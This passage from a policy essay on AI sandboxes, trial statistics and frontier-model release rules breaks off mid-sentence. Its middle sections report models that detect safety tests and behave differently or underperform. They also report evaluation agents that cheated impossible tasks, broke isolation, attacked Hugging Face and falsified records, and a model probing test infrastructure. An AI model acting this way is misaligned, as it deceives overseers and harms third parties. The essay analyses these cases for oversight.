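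The demand for a representative sample conflicts with the duty to protect vulnerable people. Utah's acne trial rightly excludes pregnant patients, but its results will provide little evidence of how the software would treat them. Medical researchers usually test on less vulnerable adults first and then study other groups separately. AI regulators could take the same approach, as long as the first permission to sell covers only the groups in the trial.

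Governments often run such experiments badly. Ranchordas reports that a 2019 review by the French Council of State found that the country's experimental laws had unclear or contradictory aims and badly chosen samples, and that officials extended experiments to everyone before evaluating the results. Utah took a related risk by allowing initial prescriptions while its first trial of renewals was still running.

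Ranchordas nevertheless supports well-designed experiments. She thinks their real value is the evidence they provide for making better laws, and that politicians' usual argument for them, that regulation stifles innovation, distracts from this. She was writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, before any AI sandbox under it had produced such evidence.

### Has Europe become a permanent test site?

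The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argued in September 2026 that the AI Act not only regulates experiments but also builds a lasting system for them, which determines where they happen, whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty. One official aim of the Act's sandboxes is to help regulators learn, and authorities must report lessons from them and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.

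Public money supports this system. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026) describes four EU-funded networks that help companies test AI and robots for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities in real conditions before selling them. The blog's author developed the argument with Phoebe Moore. Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon had earlier found, in *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (2025), that the Act gives more weight to corporate than to social interests.

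The criticism is most convincing for employees. Suppose a warehouse tries one scheduling system from January to June, a second from July to December and a third the next year. Each trial ends, but the workers are always in one. They can refuse, but few will want to annoy the manager who decides on their contracts. The authority that approves each plan should therefore have to consider how many trials the same people have already been through.

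The argument goes too far as a description of Europe in 2026. Much of the system is not yet in operation, by the blog's own account, which limits any claim about its effects. The blog also leaves open what would replace the trials. If van de Poel is right that every new technology is an experiment, closing the sandboxes would not stop companies from experimenting on Europeans. Companies would sell their products without anyone having to write a plan, obtain consent or report the results.

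### The cost of refusing trials

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why society demands a decade of trials for a new cancer drug but let Apple sell the iPhone without any. Smartphones then changed how billions of people live. Selling an untested AI system to the public is the same kind of experiment, with far more subjects than a trial and usually no agreed end point.

Banning both trials and sale also harms people. The codes that van de Poel studied include duties to relieve existing harm as well as to avoid causing more. Patients already suffer from rushed prescribing decisions, and human drivers already kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

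Suppose that a city's 500,000 cars injure 1,000 people a year, and a company wants to replace 50,000 of them with driverless cars. If the new cars are half as dangerous as the old ones, they will prevent 50 injuries a year. If they are five times as dangerous, they will cause 400 more. A trial with 100 cars would cause less than one additional injury a year even if the new cars were five times as dangerous.

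Suppose also that a year-long trial shows whether the cars are good or bad. It would have to rely on evidence other than injuries, since there would be too few of them to tell. Compared with immediate sale, testing first leads to 50 more injuries if the cars are good, because the city waits a year for them, and about 400 fewer if they are bad. Testing first is therefore better if the chance that the cars are bad is higher than about one in nine. If the city forbids both the trial and the sale, and the cars are good, there will be 50 avoidable injuries every year.

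This argument works only if there is an existing harm to reduce and no safer way to reduce it. A company that could learn the same thing from a simulator or a closed track should test there first.

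## Can a limited trial show that a system is safe enough to sell?

The argument for trying 100 driverless cars before replacing 50,000 relied on the assumption that a year on the road would show whether the new cars were good. That is true if bad cars fail often. If their failures are rare but severe, the trial may end without one, and the city would know little more about the cars than it did before.

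### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is then the one for which

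(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The formula works well for more than about 30 patients.

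After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A system that failed that often would still pass such a trial about one time in 20. If the company then sold it and customers used it a million times a year, it could fail 1,000 times a year despite its perfect trial record. That might be tolerable if each failure meant an acne cream that didn't work, but hardly if it meant a missed case of sepsis.

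Utah can learn little about safety from the first phase of its prescription trial. If doctors review 250 renewals in a group of drugs and find no dangerous error, the same formula shows that the true rate could still be 1.2 percent, or 120 dangerous renewals in every 10,000.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were as safe as hoped.

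Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer, because the company has to distinguish two low rates from each other.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
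| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20 percent safer and that the company wants an 80 percent chance of proving it. If they are only 5 percent safer, the distance needed to prove it from deaths rises to 215 billion miles, which the 100 cars would take nearly 10,000 years to drive.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure in a large trial, though not in a small one. If a company completed California's 50,000 driverless test miles without injuring anyone, the upper bound on its injury rate would be 6,000 per 100 million miles, almost 80 times the human rate.

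Evidence from outside the road test can reduce these distances. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method that combines test miles with an assessor's existing confidence in a car. If that confidence is high, it may become feasible to drive the miles still needed. But the confidence must come from other evidence, such as engineering analysis or simulation, and the road test then mainly confirms it. A maker that cannot explain how its model works will find such confidence harder to justify.

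### Why uncontrolled development spoils the calculation

The 3/*n* bound applies to future sales only if the system stays the same, later uses resemble those in the trial, and somebody notices the failures.

A system that keeps learning after release violates the assumption that it stays the same. If a hospital program retrains every night and handles 3,000 patients in 100 days, each version handles only 30 of them. Even if a version makes no errors, its failure rate could be as high as about one in ten, and its record doesn't show how next month's version will perform. Ordinary updates cause a milder form of the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that companies typically update self-driving cars while road testing continues. One reason it gives for still treating the failure rate as roughly constant is that separate safety systems without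 machine learning may keep the whole car's rate low and stable. Makers of other learning products could also use a fixed part that blocks dangerous outputs, whatever the rest of the system has learned.

Even a frozen model can behave in unforeseen ways after a trial, because later uses may not resemble those in the trial. A chatbot that 3,000 volunteers used for recipes and homework may fail the first time someone asks about an overdose. Even a narrow product, such as a self-driving car, can meet new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence a car's safe driving in winter provides about its safety in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter traffic scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer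 ones. The calculation assumes that the car itself does not change, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

The uses in a trial may also be less independent than they look. Suppose ten hospitals try the sepsis alarm on 3,000 patients in total, and it fails at any hospital that uses a certain brand of blood analyser. For that fault, the trial amounts to ten tests rather than 3,000. Even if the alarm works at all ten hospitals, it could still fail at a quarter of all hospitals.

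When development is closed to outsiders, it is doubtful that anyone who could act on a failure will notice it. If a trial's monitors catch only one failure in five, 3,000 uses without a recorded failure provide only as much evidence as 600 fully monitored uses, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. A regulator who sees only the company's summary cannot estimate what fraction of failures the monitors catch.

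Poor records can mislead even an honest company. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it interrupts twice without need and twice fails to interrupt when it should. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish an annoying stop from a possible collision. The paper finds that conclusions from such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Some errors are also hard to recognise. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise, much as doctors must guess whether a patient treated early would have developed sepsis.

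### Models that recognise a test

A trial can differ from later use simply because a capable model recognises the test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about which kind it was reading. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so the problem will probably grow.

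A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and one that does may not change its behaviour as a result. The evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is mixed.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), located the activity associated with recognising a test in several open-weight models, then strengthened or weakened it. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tasks, though *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the change varied between models. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppressing this activity led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation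 with misuse, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be less careful with real users than its test results suggest. Anthropic also considers a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real criminals.

Other researchers tell the model that it is being tested. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models told this distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but also underperformed slightly more on some tasks. All three changes make a model look safer. The underperformance is misleading because a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills seems harmless, even though it may have those skills.

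A model's behavior also depends on what kind of test its reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it answered risky requests. When the reasoning described the user as testing the model's ability to follow instructions, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when the reasoning described the user as testing the model's limits. A tester who only counts how often a model mentions a test would miss this difference.

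Knecht and colleagues (2026), however, found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the reasoning of eight open-weight models changed their answers little. This is less reassuring about awareness of testing that models don't write down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write code in a slightly different style when it seemed to be in a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning, a gap of 7.0 percent between test and real use remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 percent. A model can therefore behave differently in tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

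The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research put several models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on a measure of recognising the scenario and adjusting its answers, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17 percent. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a buyer should not read it as a sign of honesty.

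*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right, because a favourable report would have shown the public only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

The problem hardly affects the sepsis alarm, which reads blood pressure and temperature and cannot distinguish a trial from normal use. For chatbots and agents, it is a reason to prefer real-world trials to laboratory ones, because a model working for actual customers has fewer clues that it is being tested. The tester should also compare behaviour in the trial with behaviour after release, and treat any sudden change as a warning.

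### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A laboratory test has a great advantage over a trial on the public because its failures are supposed to stay inside the laboratory, but this containment failed in July 2026. On 8 July OpenAI began an evaluation of hacking skills in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to break into a piece of target software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents should have worked in complete isolation from one another. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack the company Hugging Face, and California is now suing OpenAI over the break-in.

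METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, traced the attack to an effort to cheat. Some agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their task in the intended way, and the attack was partly meant to defeat that check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

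Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment but thought it would help the group.

METR's account is unusually detailed but has limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of which lacked a small part of the agents' activity. They could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the period they investigated, and METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the redactions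 left out nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report mentions. The agreed scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

The incident shows that a test can be called "controlled" because its designers intended to control it, even if they failed to. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, and a regulator who read the plan beforehand would have seen that it called for isolation. According to METR, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began. A tester in control of the agents would have stopped the attack on the first day, without relying on Hugging Face to do it.

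The incident also makes the evaluation weaker evidence. Agents that share discoveries and assign each other work are not independent, so their runs are not thousands of separate tests. METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, so a clean record from such a test could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the record was false.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case from its own work. It accidentally set an impossible hacking test, and the model tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The attempt triggered a security alert but caused no damage. In both cases, an impossible task led a model to look for a way around the test. Evaluators can easily check that every task has a solution, but they also need to test the environment itself. Before an authority accepts results from a capable agent,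 it should ask who tried to break out of the test environment, what they found, and how quickly someone can shut everything down.

### What studies of sandboxes have measured

If regulatory sandboxes made products safer, the records of firms that have been through them might show it, but most of the available findings do not address product safety.

The best evidence is about investment. Cornelli and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, estimate that a place in Britain's financial sandbox helped firms raise about 15 percent more capital. Investors may have concluded that the products were better, or only that the regulator was less likely to object to them, but neither conclusion would show customers how often the products fail.

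The Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms that had completed tests in the first group in its sandbox were moving towards a wider launch. This is good news if the products were sound, but a sandbox that never stopped a bad product would also produce a high figure. Readers therefore also need to know how many products the tests improved or kept off the market.

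Legal learning is easier to demonstrate for AI. Spain's pilot produced guidelines that other companies can use, and Germany's simulation produced a guide for medical device makers. These documents can prevent harm if they help companies follow good rules, though no one has yet measured whether they do.

No comparable finding shows that an AI sandbox has reduced injuries, wrongful rejections or other harm. Utah has received no reports of a serious incident in the Doctronic trial, but doctors were still approving every renewal. Spain's first group had only 12 systems, so even if none of them ever hurts anyone, one in five similar systems could still be harmful.

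A proper comparison would need many more products. Suppose that 10 percent of AI products sold without a sandbox cause serious harm, and that going through one cuts this to 5 percent. Researchers would have to follow more than 400 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No country will soon have that many products to compare. Researchers would also have to adjust for careful companies being more likely to apply.

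Authorities could start by counting the faults that trials reveal, which they can do now. Each exit report could list these faults, how serious they were, whether the company already knew about them and whether it fixed them. Utah's removal of two drugs from its programme is worth recording, although it owed more to the medical licensing board's complaint than to the trial. A list of faults would not prove how much harm a sandbox prevents, but a scheme that never found any would be hard to justify.

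### Must a trial prove safety?

Defenders of trials can accept all this and reply that it sets the wrong standard. On their view, a trial should catch common failures cheaply. Monitoring, gradual expansion and recall can deal with the rare ones after the sale. A trial of 3,000 independent uses does the first job well:

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 uses |
|---|---|
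| 1 in 100 | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 percent |

A company can also use the 3/*n* bound to decide how fast to expand. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000, so another 3,000 uses should cause at most about three failures on average. If those also go well, the company can allow 6,000 more, again with at most about three failures expected. Ten such doublings bring the total to about three million uses. Going straight from 3,000 uses to three million would risk up to about 3,000 failures. Salako and Muhammad describe a more rigorous version, in which early limits contain the risk while safe operation gradually justifies more confidence.

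Kalra and Paddock reach a similar conclusion from the enormous mileages that proof of safety would require. Since no company can prove a car's safety on the road before selling it, they recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives, with safety reviews scheduled in advance. This is the best answer to the statistical problem, and it means that the trial continues after the car goes on sale, with more people involved.

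A staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough for failures to appear. A car crash is obvious at once, but kidney damage from a wrongly renewed prescription may take months to discover. If the first case comes to light after five months and the company has doubled its patients every month, it will have 32 times as many patients by then. For slow harm, the length of each stage should depend on how long the harm takes to develop, even if the company reaches the required number of uses sooner.

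Monitoring after the sale has to make up for the proof of safety that the trial could not give. Because it observes real use, it partly avoids the problem of systems recognising that they are being tested. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May and based partly on 25 interviews with experts, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of the same task. A decline in oversight could therefore weaken both the trial and the monitoring meant to back it up. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators standard rights of access and strengthening safeguards after release. These proposals are sensible, but a company that relies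 on monitoring should first have to show what share of deliberately planted failures its monitors catch.

The company must also be able to recall the system. It can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes and take a fleet of cars off the road within a day, but it cannot take back open weights once it has released them.

Finally, the reply depends on society being able to withstand the first few failures. Three bad prescriptions are serious, but doctors can treat the patients and the company can correct the software. If a single failure could disable a power grid or help someone start an epidemic, an expected three failures per stage would be intolerable, and so would waiting for the first one to find out whether the system was safe.

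## Should the most capable models need permission before release?

Staged release doesn't help if the first failure is a disaster, so some lawmakers want a public authority to approve the most capable models before anyone outside the laboratory can use them. In Europe and America, developers still decide for themselves whether to release a model. China comes closest to a permission system. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public, though the assessment mostly covers political and other unlawful content.

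### Europe lets the developer judge first

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Such a model is presumed to pose a *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

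The Act does not define acceptable risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers should decide for themselves what is acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

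For each risk, the developer works out how the model could cause harm, defines levels of risk and states which levels it would accept. It then tests the model and allows a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Under the code, the developer may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

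Suppose a developer decides that the risk of losing control of a model becomes unacceptable once the model can copy itself to an outside server without help. In 200 attempts, the model completes nine of the ten necessary steps but never the tenth. The developer could call the risk acceptable because the model has never copied itself unaided. A more cautious developer would not release the model, since a user might supply the missing step or the next update might enable the model to complete it. The code requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its size.

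Outsiders have a limited role. Independent evaluators must test the model before release unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the release, but the report does not need the office's approval. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one.

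The Commission's main powers apply after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require safeguards if the results raise serious concern. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover developers that did not sign the code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025.

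This may be enough for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but not for harm that happens in the first week.

### California relies on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to stop a release. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

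A company could therefore find an alarming ability in its model, disclose it and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed that. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, regard the law as a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

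New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in America and abroad. Disclosure is a good way to learn what a stricter law should require, but it does little to restrain a company that has already decided to take the risk.

### An American permit that officially does not exist

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

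Six weeks later, the arrangement looked less voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

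The public cannot judge which account is right. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* that the White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* which models the framework covers and who may read it. Five Democratic senators had already complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration...*, 2026).

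A secret permit system has most of the drawbacks of a public one and few of the benefits. Companies cannot plan for it, customers cannot find out what requirements a model had to meet, and a government can use it to favour its friends.

Alongside the review, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its main elements as independent audits and stronger internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit may therefore end after the model's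 launch, too late to delay it.

### Who could stop a release under the American bills?

Congress has three serious proposals for frontier models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth text is a draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises it. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead relax existing rules.

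| Proposal | Who can stop a release | On what evidence | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | Checks by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | As long as the order lasts |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Checks by independent organisations | Until the regulator approves the model |
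| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against government standards | As long as the order lasts |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A detailed case from the department, which the court judges afresh | As long as the court orders |

The proposals differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. Under the MONITOR Act, a model cannot be released until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model can be released unless someone intervenes. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models under the MONITOR Act and let dangerous ones through under the other two proposals.

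The SAFE AI Act goes furthest: government evaluators would test models before the company's own staff used them and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

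The FRONTIER Act has become more similar to competing proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The original version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

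Anthropic's draft makes it hardest to stop a model. The Commerce Department would need its own case that the model is dangerous, separate from any outside evaluator's findings, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

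There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because after a summer of unwritten demands from the White House, companies have grounds to fear that the government will block models for political reasons. But a judge new to the subject may need months to decide, and harm could occur sooner. California's rules for driverless cars handle this better by letting officials stop the cars at once and letting the company demand a hearing afterward. Similarly, a regulator could hold back a model for 30 days and need a court's agreement to extend the hold. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the passage on state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and failed containment.

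Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the SAFE sponsors' announcement mentions a maximum length for an order. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in six months, so a six-month "temporary" order might amount to a ban. Every order should therefore state what the developer has to show to end it, as California did when it took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways.

### Britain declines to go first

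In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). They include the lack of legal powers to examine models, verify companies' safety claims and stop a dangerous system. The government had announced its own security plans in October, including some changes to legislation (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

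The British government does not plan to require tests, however. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a purely British law could restrict access to foreign technology. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister.

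His fear has some basis, since a developer could launch elsewhere first and leave British firms waiting. But few companies would give up the British market to avoid a four-week test, and Britain could shorten the wait by accepting another country's test results. Britain's AI Security Institute also already tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation.

That cooperation may be less secure than it looks. Conner leaves open whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain would have to rely on tests it cannot see, and a legal right of access would become more valuable but also harder to enforce.

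### How developers ration access themselves

Developers can also limit a release without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own programs and in widely used open-source code.

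Anthropic relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse, and monitored them less strictly than it would have monitored the public. It ran automatic checks for misuse but did not let them block the partners' requests, because a defender looking for a flaw often asks the same questions as an attacker.

Anthropic made the wider release of models of this class conditional on better safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It sensibly planned to try these first on a less capable model, but it set no numerical threshold for the safeguards. A public authority would want to know what share of attack requests they must stop, and who measures it.

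OpenAI took a broader approach. In February 2026 it began offering vetted access for cybersecurity. Individuals prove their identity, and companies apply for their teams. In April it extended the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and gave the most thoroughly vetted users a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Customers who don't let OpenAI keep records of their use may face tighter limits, because the company can't see what they do. OpenAI also has a consortium for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak.

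| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Individuals and teams that pass checks |
| Permitted use | Defensive security work | Defensive security work |
| Main safeguard | The choice of partners | Identity checks and monitoring |
| Route to wider use | Safeguards that block dangerous outputs | More users, with greater freedom after stricter vetting |

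These schemes resemble the limited authorisations for driverless cars, except that the company issues its own permit. They gave defenders a head start, which a ban would not have done. But they let a few companies decide which hospitals, banks and governments may protect themselves first. A small water company in Portugal probably needs the help more than Apple does, and if left out, it would have had no authority to appeal to.

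### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has gone further than limiting access. According to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

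The company also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that California requires from makers of driverless cars. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. Two reviews are more useful than a single check before launch, because the accident that caused the pause involved a model that was not on sale.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop work for 11 days without losing its place in the market. It also shows the limits of self-restraint, since OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed. If a competitor had been about to launch a better model, the same managers might have decided differently.

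### Why a developer's own judgement may not be enough

A company does not bear all the harm it might cause. Suppose a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, and one more month of work would remove the danger. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $50 million. If a month's delay costs it $200 million in sales, the company gains by releasing the model now, even though waiting would be far better for society.

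Neither liability nor insurance can correct this, because no company or insurer could pay $50 trillion. The threat of damages may be enough to make the company careful about smaller harms, so a permit makes more sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon than for one that might give bad legal advice.

Campaigners also argue that companies have not earned enough trust to regulate themselves. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups said developers had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent tests before any internal or external use.

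Medicines are the usual precedent. American law has required makers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe since 1962. The requirement followed the thalidomide disaster, in which an inadequately tested drug caused severe birth defects. A company must also submit its plan to the Food and Drug Administration before it gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency then has 30 days to put the trial on hold.

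Carpenter and Ezell examined how well this model fits AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a government licence depends at least partly on required experiments. They conclude that a simple copy of drug regulation would fit frontier models badly, for four reasons:

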